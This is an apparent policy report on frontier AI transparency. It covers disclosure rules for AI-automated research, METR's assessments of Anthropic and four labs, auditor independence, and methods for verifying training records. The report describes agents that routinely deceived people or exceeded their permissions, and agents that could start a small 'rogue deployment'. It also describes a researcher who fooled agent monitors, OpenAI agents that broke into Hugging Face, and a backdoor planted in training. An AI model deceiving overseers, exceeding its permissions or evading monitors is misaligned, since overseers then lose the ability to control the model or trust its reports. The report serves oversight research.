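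Companies already rely on their models for this work. Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion* cites an early 2026 TIME report that Claude wrote about 70% to 90% of the code Anthropic used to develop future models. OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex had helped build itself, and Google DeepMind said one of its models had made its own training more efficient. People may still choose the experiments and interpret the results, so writing most of the code isn't the same as doing most of the research. But if models take over those jobs too, each generation could help build a better one with less and less human involvement, a process called recursive self-improvement.

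### What the rules require

Under SB 53, California learns about internal use mainly from the confidential risk summaries that large developers send its Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. The law doesn't specify what a summary must contain. If a model began running most of a company's experiments in April, the company could mention this in July, or leave it out if it judged the change didn't affect catastrophic risk.

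The office's yearly public report covers only incidents, so the state doesn't have to publish even an anonymised account of internal use. Singer and colleagues' *Trust but Verify* lists recursive self-improvement among the problems California still has to address.

The EU's AI Act applies to models that a company places on the market. Its recitals, the explanatory text before the articles, exclude a model used purely for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A model that generates training data for a commercial chatbot might count as essential to the chatbot, but a company could argue otherwise. Under the Code of Practice, a company must send the AI Office its full report only when a model enters the market, so it may never have to do so for a model it keeps internal. Until a model enters the market, the Code doesn't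 require the company to tell the public about its internal use.

### Reports on AI that does AI research

In October 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that major developers disclose whether and how much they use their own AI to develop new models. According to PYMNTS's *AI Disclosure Proposal Targets How Models Help Build Their Successors* (2026), the proposal is meant to give federal officials a better view of this cycle, which may be accelerating. The group had described such a scheme in August in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), its blueprint for a federal law.

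The blueprint would treat automated AI research as a danger that needs its own reports, for three reasons. Faster research speeds up every other risk, from cyberattacks to biological weapons, and could outpace the regulator's updates to its standards. Human oversight shrinks as automation grows, which makes the reports both more necessary and harder to set up. Experts also disagree about whether automated research would lead to runaway progress or stall, and the companies that hold the evidence that could settle the question have an incentive to keep it private.

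The scheme would cover any company that has trained, or started training, a model using at least 10^26 operations and has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. This spending test replaces the revenue test that the states use. Each company would file a report every quarter, and another within four business days of discovering a material change in how far it has automated its research. The group borrowed this schedule from the reports that listed American companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

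The filings would rest mainly on quantities an examiner can check, such as the share of computing power used for autonomous work. Companies' own estimates, such as how many researcher hours the AI replaced, would only supplement them. A company would also report what share of the AI's output people examined, whether they had enough time and information to judge it, and whether they could step in before it entered the wider research. These conditions matter because an engineer who approves 300 changes an hour isn't really overseeing them. Companies would face penalties for knowingly false statements, but not for a truthful disclosure alone.

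Some developers have moved in this direction voluntarily. In September 2026 Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed three public measures: how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee a company's AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic also published a snapshot of its own figures. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, OpenAI has argued that disclosing risks, incidents and safeguards is "necessary, but not sufficient", because the public also needs to understand how the most capable systems drive research inside companies.

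Computing power is the most concrete of these measures. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) calls for companies to report regularly how they divide it between AI research, safety research and customers, and for outside auditors to check the figures. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes the steps. The company logs each job's purpose, user, model, chip type and hours of use. It then adjusts the hours for how powerful each chip is, sorts the jobs into capabilities research and everything else, and publishes the totals. In the paper's hypothetical example, a company at full speed uses 66% of its computing power for capabilities research, while one that has deliberately slowed down uses 20% for it and 51% for serving customers.

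| Possible figure | What it could reveal | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of code written by AI | How much routine work people have handed over | People may still make every important decision |
| Share of research computing power used by autonomous agents | How much research runs without a person directing it | A decisive idea may need very little computing power |
| Share of AI output that people examined | Whether oversight keeps up with the volume | A reviewer may approve work without understanding it |
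| Rate of progress on a fixed set of tasks | Whether research is speeding up | Developers may train for those tasks, or the tasks may become too easy |
| Division of computing power between research, safety and customers | How hard the company is pushing towards its next model | Companies may label capabilities research as safety research |

No single figure would be enough. If autonomous agents' share of computing power doubled while progress stayed flat, the company might just be wasting computing power. But if both rose while people examined less of the output, a regulator would have good reason to visit the company.

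The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of one proposed federal framework, objects that there are no agreed methods for measuring recursive self-improvement. It also warns against having the government develop such methods together with the companies it would measure. This is a strong objection to a law that would halt research once an index of self-improvement reached a fixed number, but a weaker one to reporting, because a regulator can learn from several imperfect figures over time and doesn't need a definition of recursive self-improvement to count chip-hours. The Institute for Progress' *Preparing for Automated AI R&D* favours policies that would be worth having even if automated research proves unlikely, and puts transparency first among its seven areas for action. Reporting easily meets that standard, since even two years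 of flat figures would be useful information.

### What a share offering brought out

Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, and its filings contain information that no AI safety law requires it to publish. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company's core business plan is "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and it expects to lose to rivals if it fails. An amended filing of 2 November disclosed $895.4 billion of commitments to buy computing power (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). A year earlier, Anthropic had earned no points for computing power in the Stanford transparency index. The total still didn't show investors how much went into any particular model.

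In a further amendment on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI-accelerated progress, which applies whether the company observes the acceleration or only expects it. Anthropic said it based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. SB 53 would not have required this announcement. At most, California would have received the underlying assessment in a confidential summary.

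Securities law, by contrast, penalises some omissions. People who buy shares in an offering can sue if the documents omit a material fact that investors needed to avoid being misled, and the company is generally liable even if it took care. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. A company that tells investors its future depends on AI-driven research would struggle to argue that a safety threshold for that research is unimportant. Anthropic may have volunteered the statement anyway. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also has rules for publishing and redacting risk reports, so the news might eventually have come out that way.

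The duty has large gaps, mainly because it covers only material information. Investors care about a danger only as far as it could affect the company's value, so a near miss that caused no financial loss may never appear in a filing. Materiality also depends on the size of the company. A threshold that is plainly material to Anthropic might not be to Google, which earns most of its money from advertising. Crowell & Moring's *Investor Advisory Committee Recommends SEC Disclosure Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* describes advice to the SEC that companies report AI's effects on their internal operations, such as job losses and cybersecurity risks, but only if these are material.

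Private companies mostly escape these duties. In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) propose reversing changes made by a 2012 law that let large private firms avoid public reporting. They also propose a standing section on AI in annual reports and a dedicated item for AI incidents on Form 8-K, which listed companies use to announce major events between regular reports. But they want disclosure to focus on material impacts, "not abstract capabilities". That would probably leave out an internal model that could build cyberweapons but had not yet affected the business.

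The SEC also doesn't check whether what a company says about its models is true. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard warning that no regulator has judged whether the document is accurate or adequate. Long filings can also be uninformative. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) notes that the company mentions "existential risk to humanity", while Mowshowitz complains that it does so only briefly and plays the danger down. Both descriptions can be right, because lawyers write these pages to protect the company from lawsuits, and they can do that by listing every danger without estimating any of them.

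### Would the figures help competitors?

Developers object that such figures would reveal their competitive position and speed up their rivals. If one company reported that agents now ran most of its experiments and that its progress had doubled, every competitor would learn that the approach works and move chips and staff to copy it. Anthropic gave a similar reason for redacting much of the evidence behind METR's November estimate of how much Anthropic's progress had accelerated. The concern is about safety as well as profit, because disclosures meant to make the race between developers visible could also intensify it.

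Disclosing results but not methods is part of the answer. Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024), by a policy analyst and a former OpenAI researcher who disagreed with each other about SB 1047, proposed telling the public when a company first observes a major new capability, but not how the company achieved it. A government institute could make the announcement without naming the company. Even if nobody guessed which company it was, rivals would still learn that the capability is possible.

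Delaying publication would protect developers more, because a six-month-old figure gives rivals little help with current decisions but still lets outside researchers see a trend. Six months is too late for a regulator, who would need the same figure immediately and in confidence.

Aggregate figures are of limited use because they can hide outliers from the public while still revealing information to competitors. Suppose officials announce that agents use an average of 60% of research computing power at three companies. The company at 40% can work out that its two rivals average 70%, but the public can't tell whether one of them has reached 95%. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes that the government publish aggregate reports and also require each company to publish summaries on safety, evaluation and oversight, where commercial sensitivity is lowest. Companies would report everything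 else only to the government, and that information would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests.

Confidential filing answers most of the competitive objection, provided officials can keep the filings secure. But outside experts and rival companies would not see the filings. Lifland wants companies to slow down together, which requires them to see what share of computing power each of the others puts into research. Publishing that percentage each quarter, while keeping the detailed logs confidential, would reveal much less than describing the experiments.

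## Independent assessment and audit

When a company reports how it divides its computing power, it sorts the jobs into categories itself, and readers have to trust that sorting unless someone from outside can look at the logs. People use "evaluation", "review" and "audit" almost interchangeably for outside checks, but the words cover four activities that each need different access.

| | Access it needs | What it can establish | What it can miss |
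|---|---|---|---|
| Testing a model | The model, preferably with its reasoning visible and its filters off | The least the model can do | How the company uses and guards the model |
| Reviewing the company's argument | The full risk report and the data behind it | Whether the evidence supports the conclusion | Facts the company left out |
| Auditing compliance | The company's rules, and the records and staff that show whether it followed them | Whether the company kept its promises | Whether the promises were any good |
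| Embedded assessment | Systems, documents and colleagues, much as an employee has | How the company works in practice | Whatever the company excludes |

METR, the nonprofit evaluator, has done all of these at Anthropic except the compliance audit. METR said in an earlier post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that it had not meant to claim to have audited anything or provided meaningful oversight.

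### From ten days of testing to a desk inside the company

Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had access to the model for ten business days and gave it a few tasks, such as an open-ended research project. These tests only supplemented material from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. Anthropic could also edit the summary of the assessment that appeared in its system card.

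Tests are better evidence of what a model can do than of what it can't, because a model may fail a task it can do if the testers use the wrong prompts. A major advantage of tests is that, once a model is public, anyone can run them without the developer's permission. METR has tested several DeepSeek models without the company's involvement.

Reviewing a developer's argument can expose weak reasoning that testing the model wouldn't. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey with poorly framed questions, and had counted one missing answer as a no. It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR agreed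 only because other evidence, including its own tests, had since shown that the model couldn't do research in key fields.

A reviewer usually works from what the company chooses to share. Anthropic's argument about a model's risks from automated R&D drew heavily on unpublished internal tests and monitoring. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the reviewers had not considered whether it was right to leave this material out. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage by the same model, it received a fuller version than the public did. Such access lets a reviewer judge the redactions as well as the argument.

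A compliance audit is narrower and can be more conclusive. If a company commits in its framework to an outside test before every release, an auditor can compare the test and release dates. But many companies write only that they "may consider" such steps, so an auditor could accurately report full compliance by a company that had committed to almost nothing.

Embedded assessors can find problems that nobody at the company has written down. In early 2026, a METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors its AI agents for severe misbehaviour. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the researcher played the part of a misbehaving model and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they could also have read the researcher's notes, as they can read a model's written reasoning.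 METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do the same. An assessor who could only send the company questions would have struggled to discover the weakness or why it was less serious than it seemed.

### Four companies in one pilot

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* combined several of these methods. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, and the report covered 16 February to 16 March. METR assessed whether the AI agents working inside these companies could start and sustain a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

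Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning. The companies also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how fast they were improving, and how staff used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with that company on which confidential facts could be made public, and then wrote the joint report.

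METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have made it robust against a serious effort to shut it down. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the task or appear to. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken extreme steps to gain long-term power. It expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

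METR studied companies over a period, rather than a model at its launch, so it could cover systems that no customer had used. The companies had no right to approve the joint report. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response.

METR was frank about the concessions it made to do this work. A company could withdraw without explanation until it approved the use of its confidential information, and METR would not have told the public. Companies could also redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned this only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. It acknowledged that its need for good relationships with the companies affected which redactions it challenged. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite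 comparisons between the companies.

The right to leave silently is the most troubling of these concessions, since a company with something to hide has the best reason to use it. If a fifth company had joined and then left, readers would have seen the same report. The lack of comparisons is also a problem. Diners in Los Angeles could avoid a restaurant with a C in the window, but readers of METR's report can't tell which of the four companies had the weakest monitoring, so that company is under no more pressure than the others. METR stands by its conclusions, but wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what companies must disclose to the assessor and the public.

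### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

In its next large assessment, METR examined how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff on the work from 12 August to 29 October. It held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but did not pay it.

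*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR better access than METR had expected, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but neither asked for nor received the models themselves. It also learned when particular models had become available to most Anthropic employees, which lets an assessor place unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones.

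Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3.

The main measurement behind this uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into a single score. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only the error in each model's score. METR got results from 1.1 to 2.9 when it tried other reasonable analyses, such as changing its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. When it included other developers' models, it got 1.4. That figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the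 later rise look steeper than it was, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

On the benchmarks alone, Anthropic's progress might have barely accelerated or almost tripled in speed. METR also used other evidence to reach its estimate of "about twice" and its guess that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up by October. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave this little weight. A researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon instead of two days may still have to wait for the training run.

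Readers can't see most of the other evidence. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and the evaluators wrote in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had removed a majority of the evidence they found most informative. They were free to disclose this and to say which findings depended on the redacted evidence. They published a table of the important evidence they could and couldn't discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. This makes the redactions more damaging, because another expert who saw the same evidence might have reached a different conclusion.

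A committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic to explain the redactions. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's British and Irish business, replied in a letter of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, that the redacted information was commercially very sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White refused to give the committee the unredacted report. "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work," White wrote, and called this a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

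### The public and private versions of one report

METR could also compare Anthropic's public statements with its internal documents. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into its production systems (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). It also reported that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

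Anthropic was less sure in the private version. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and it thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

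Anthropic's public wording matched its best guess, so it wasn't false, and a law against materially false statements probably wouldn't cover it. But a reader would have assumed that the true figure was well below two. Small differences in wording matter when a company is close to one of its own thresholds. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic announced in its amended share filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The timing alone doesn't show that the review prompted the announcement.

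Other METR staff reviewed a different part of the same report, on the danger of models acting against their developers' wishes, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They worked only from the internal report and had none of their colleagues' access. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but did neither and asked only for minor changes.

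The reviewers also found that the private version gave a worse impression than the public one. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), an article on a Japanese news site, reports that the private version included examples of worrying behaviour by models and of how the monitors had responded. These examples made the reviewers think some forms of sabotage more likely, and the monitoring weaker, than they would have from the public version. They recommended that Anthropic publish four of the withheld items. They agreed that the overall risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do great harm, and they doubted that Anthropic's methods would reliably have detected a high risk.

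An assessor's formal rights are therefore a poor guide to how much the public will learn. Anthropic could have blocked this review entirely, but it cut nothing. METR had far better access for its larger assessment, but Anthropic removed most of the best evidence from it.

### Anthropic's terms for embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that METR had begun to receive this access. Anthropic reasons that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, so it will show the evidence to outsiders and let them publish their conclusions and reasons.

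春夏冬 reports that six METR staff received company computers, desks and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment, the effort to make models act as people intend. It withholds a few kinds of information from them, such as customers' data, legally privileged documents and the architecture of its models. Evaluators also work for other developers, and Anthropic argues that a leak about architecture would be damaging and that these details seldom matter to a risk assessment. Staff can still share them with explicit internal approval. The six work under an enforceable contract, and METR must keep its other staff out of their work.

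Anthropic gives outside evaluators three levels of access. An evaluator doing a narrow study gets the access Anthropic decides the study needs and must have approval to publish. At the next level, the evaluator sees more and can publish without approval. Anthropic can still require the evaluator to remove information in categories agreed beforehand, but the evaluator can say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified. METR's embedded team is at the highest level, with similar rights to publish but much better access.

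These terms are better for the public than those of the autumn assessment, when Anthropic could redact anything non-public. But Anthropic has the final say on whether information falls into a protected category. If it classed the evidence from the autumn assessment as sensitive intellectual property, METR could object in public but couldn't publish the evidence. METR keeps the right to say what access it received, so it could at least warn readers if Anthropic began to restrict that access.

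Anthropic is also using other evaluators. SecureBio, a biosecurity research group, reviewed the section on chemical and biological weapons in the February risk report. It received the unredacted text and 110 pages of further material, and Anthropic answered more than 70 of its questions over two months. SecureBio agreed with Anthropic that Opus 4.6 added a very low but not negligible risk of catastrophe from known weapons. It also agreed that the risk from new kinds of weapon was low but considerably more uncertain. It is now reviewing the same section of the August report. Anthropic is also working with Accenture, a consulting firm, which will test models and check safeguards.

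Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside the largest banks. The comparison fits the evaluators' access but overstates their power. A bank can't send its examiners away, and its regulator can order it to change what it does, whereas METR works at Anthropic by the company's invitation.

### Who chooses and pays the assessor

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that the research centre it works from also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

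Gyges is clearly right about authority. The charge that METR is too close to Anthropic is harder to settle. METR is funded by donations and has a policy of disclosing conflicts of interest that it can't remove. *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* adds that METR accepts no payment for its assessments, although companies give it access to their models and free use of them. METR has also published findings that embarrassed Anthropic, including that the company had plausibly crossed a threshold without saying so. Still, METR has admitted that it was slow to challenge redactions, which shows that a company can influence an assessor without paying it.

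The best evidence on whether such arrangements matter comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there had to hire an outside auditor to measure their emissions every year, and they chose and paid the auditor themselves. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment, conducted with the state regulator, that covered 473 factories.

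Under the old system, auditors reported many readings just below the legal limit. They reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, but independent teams measured the same factories and found that 59% did.

The researchers randomly selected about half of the factories for a different system, in which auditors were assigned at random and received a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent teams repeated some of the auditors' measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met a standard. The factories then reduced their pollution, mainly those that had been polluting the most.

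The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't separate the effect of random assignment from the effects of the payment and the repeat measurements. It does show that auditors measuring the same pollutants reported much more honestly when clients no longer controlled their income. Arthur Andersen's failure to stop Enron's accounting fraud suggests that the problem isn't limited to India or to small firms.

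AI assessors would be harder to organise in this way. Gujarat had many auditors who could do the work, whereas very few organisations can evaluate a frontier model, and most people with the skills to do it have worked at an AI company or know people who do. But a central fund would be feasible. Anthropic defines independence as holding no equity in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally, and it wants evaluators' funding to come eventually from a pooled fund or the government. Neither exists yet, so Anthropic pays Accenture directly. The two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years, which may make Accenture reluctant to upset Anthropic.

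### The audits that are coming

Two new requirements will soon create much more demand for auditors. In both, the companies do the hiring.

From 1 January 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year and publish an audit report. The state sets no safety standard, so auditors will mostly have to compare a company's conduct with the company's own framework. An auditor could still discover that managers had skipped a promised test, which outsiders might otherwise learn only from an employee. If the company cut such a finding from the public copy, the attorney general's office, which enforces the law, would need the unredacted report to act on it.

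The other is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that leading companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. According to Anthropic, the companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, on 31 January 2027, so the auditors will start work before they have standards to measure the companies against.

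An "independent audit" could be anything from a week of interviews to a year inside the company. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to distinguish these. Miles Brundage heads the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes such audits. At the lowest level, auditors spend a limited time on a particular system and rely heavily on what the company tells them. At higher levels, they examine more of the company, spend longer and rely less on its word. At the highest, they check continuously, using methods that should work even if the company is trying to deceive them.

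Brundage and colleagues recommend the lowest level as a baseline for all frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced. The top two levels depend partly on technical methods still in development. METR's autumn assessment was probably near the second level. It lasted eleven weeks and used a good deal of internal data, but METR had no way to verify that Anthropic had shown it everything.

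The levels measure how confident an auditor can be in a finding. Publishing them would help readers judge an audit. An insurer, for example, could refuse to rely on anything below level two, and a company that called a brief review an audit would be easier to catch. But the levels don't measure whether the rules are good, so an auditor could report with high confidence that a company followed a bad rule.

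### Audits without settled standards

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, thinks much of the enthusiasm for auditing is premature. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), written on 25 September, four days before the companies signed the Accord, focuses on the danger that people lose control of AI systems. She argues that the science of measuring this danger is too immature to support an audit.

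Financial auditors can check a company's accounts against accounting rules that took decades to develop, but there is no agreed method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but their training may simply have taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. Most of their safety claims are too vague to prove or disprove. No company's claims cover all the important questions, so even an auditor who verified every one of them would not know whether the company was safe.

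Cotra would rather have outside investigators produce evidence, as scientists do, and publish as much of it as they can. Readers would have to trust that the investigators weren't lying, but could form their own view of what the evidence meant. She expects three benefits. Companies could copy one another's safety methods, which they now learn about mainly from papers and reports that lack the necessary detail. Scientists outside the industry, who would suffer from a catastrophe but gain much less from faster progress, could help write the eventual standards. And readers could judge the evaluators, so a company would gain less from hiring a friendly one.

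METR tried to work this way when it investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. It published its methods but not its code or the prompts it used to analyse the records. Cotra thinks a careful reader of the report can interpret the events about as well as she can. The same is not true of METR's November assessment of Anthropic, published six weeks after her essay.

Her argument is persuasive for questions about how dangerous a model is, but less so for compliance. An auditor doesn't need a mature science of loss of control to find out whether a company ran the tests it promised or told the public the same thing it told its board. The Gujarat audits worked because a pollution reading is right or wrong, and independent teams could repeat it. Illinois's audits could start with equally definite facts about AI companies, such as the date staff began using a model. But politicians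 and customers might mistake a clean audit of such facts for evidence that the company's models are safe.

Anthropic gives two reasons for keeping some evidence confidential: it could help malicious people, and it is commercially sensitive. The first reason is strongest for details of how an agent got past a particular safeguard, at least until the company has fixed the weakness. The second is partly about protecting profits, but it also bears on safety, since rivals could use commercially sensitive details to speed up their own research.

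Cotra wants competitors to learn from the evidence, while Anthropic worries about that happening. But Cotra is mainly interested in how companies test, train and monitor their models for safety, and Anthropic described its November redactions as protecting information about speed, so their positions conflict less than they appear to. The two kinds of information are often mixed, and an honest company would sometimes find it hard to publish one without the other, though not always. Jurkovic and colleagues had read the passages that Anthropic withheld from its August report, and they still thought it should publish four of them.

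At present the company that benefits from a redaction also decides whether to make it. A government institute such as AISI could read the full text and judge whether each cut was necessary, without revealing anything to rivals. Cryptographic or hardware checks may eventually let a company prove that a figure is correct without exposing the data behind it. Neither approach would let outside scientists argue with METR about what the hidden evidence means.

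## Technical verification of developers' claims

A developer may be able to prove some claims about its evidence while keeping the evidence itself secret. In technical verification, an outsider uses measurement, cryptography or special hardware to check a claim about a model without relying on the company's word.

Most of the research concerns three kinds of claim. A company may claim that a particular model produced a particular answer, which matters because evaluators may test one model while customers get another. It may claim that it trained a model on certain data and used no more computing power than it reported, which matters because most of the laws' thresholds depend on the amount of computing power used. Or it may claim that a data centre isn't being used to train a secret model, which is the hardest claim to check because the company has to show that something did not happen.

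### Fixing the record in advance

Most of the methods start with a commitment. The company runs a file through a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters, and publishes the string. The string doesn't reveal the file, but changing one letter of the file would change the string completely, and nobody has a practical way to make a second file with the same string. If the company later shows the file to an inspector, she can hash it and confirm that it is the one the company committed to.

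A company with a million log entries can hash them in pairs, then hash the results in pairs, and so on until a single string covers the whole log. This structure is called a Merkle tree. The company can then prove to an inspector that an entry belongs to the log by showing that entry and about 20 intermediate strings, without exposing the rest.

Cryptographic commitments take little computation and programmers already use them widely, but they only stop a company from changing its records later. If an engineer logged a capabilities experiment as safety research, the commitment would preserve the false label. Inspectors need other methods to check whether a record was accurate when it was made.

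### Re-running parts of a training run

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes how to test the record of a training run. The developer gives the inspector the training data in the order it was used, the code and settings, and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). The inspector loads one checkpoint, trains it on the stated data and compares the result with the next checkpoint. The two never match exactly, because chips round numbers slightly differently from run to run, so the inspector accepts that part of the record if the difference is small compared with how far the weights moved between the two checkpoints.

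A dishonest developer could try to build a false record backwards from the finished model by choosing convenient starting weights or a convenient data order. To prevent this, Choi and colleagues derive the starting weights and the data order from a hash of the whole dataset, so changing a single item of data would change both unpredictably.

Re-running everything would take as much compute as the original training, so they also devised a quicker test. A model does slightly better on text it has just trained on than on comparable text it has never seen, and this advantage fades over time. The inspector can therefore check whether the advantage appears at the right checkpoint. If run on 1% of the data, these tests would take about 1.3% of the original training compute.

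In experiments on GPT-2 (124 million parameters), the quick tests detected a record that combined two training runs and another with invented checkpoints. They couldn't detect secret extra data, because an inspector can't test for text she doesn't know about. Re-running the affected segment revealed it, even when the extra data added only 5%.

GPT-2 is thousands of times smaller than the largest models, so this is far from a demonstration at the frontier. The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, which developers now rely on heavily, because the model learns from its own attempts at tasks and nobody can fix the data beforehand. Another problem is that the inspector sees all the developer's secrets. The two sides could instead run the checks on a sealed computer cluster they both trust, but Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*,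 call such shared infrastructure "a tall order".

### How many segments to check

If a fraction f of the segments in a training record are false and the inspector re-runs n of them at random, the chance that all n are true is (1 − f)^n. Her chance of finding at least one false segment is then 1 − (1 − f)^n. If 1% are false and she re-runs 300, that chance is about 95%.

| Share of segments that are false | Chance of detection with 300 re-runs | Re-runs needed for a 95% chance |
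|---|---|---|
| 10% | Almost 100% | 29 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 26% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 3% | About 30,000 |

The total number of segments determines how much of the original compute the check takes, though it doesn't appear in the formula. Re-running 300 segments would take 0.3% of that compute if the developer divided the run into 100,000 segments, and 30% if it divided the run into 1,000. Shorter segments take less compute to check but require more checkpoints. The weights of a 405-billion-parameter model take up about 810 gigabytes, so saving them 100,000 times would take about 81 petabytes, before counting the other data needed to restart training. To reduce the storage needed, Choi and colleagues suggest having the inspector pick a long segment, which the developer re-runs while saving more checkpoints. The inspector then picks a shorter piece to check herself.

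The 95% figure depends on three assumptions. The developer must commit to the whole record before it learns which segments the inspector will choose, or it could make only those segments accurate. A re-run must also always expose a false segment. If re-runs do so only half the time, the chance of detection falls from 95% to 78%. Finally, accurate segments must almost never fail the test, because a false-alarm rate of 1% would give a 95% chance of at least one false accusation in 300 re-runs.

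The formula also measures how much of the record is false, but the inspector cares about how much harm the false part could do. A developer that planted a backdoor might need to falsify only one segment in 100,000, and 300 re-runs would have a 0.3% chance of finding it. Finally, the record must be complete, since sampling can't find a training run that isn't in it.

### Proving which model gave an answer

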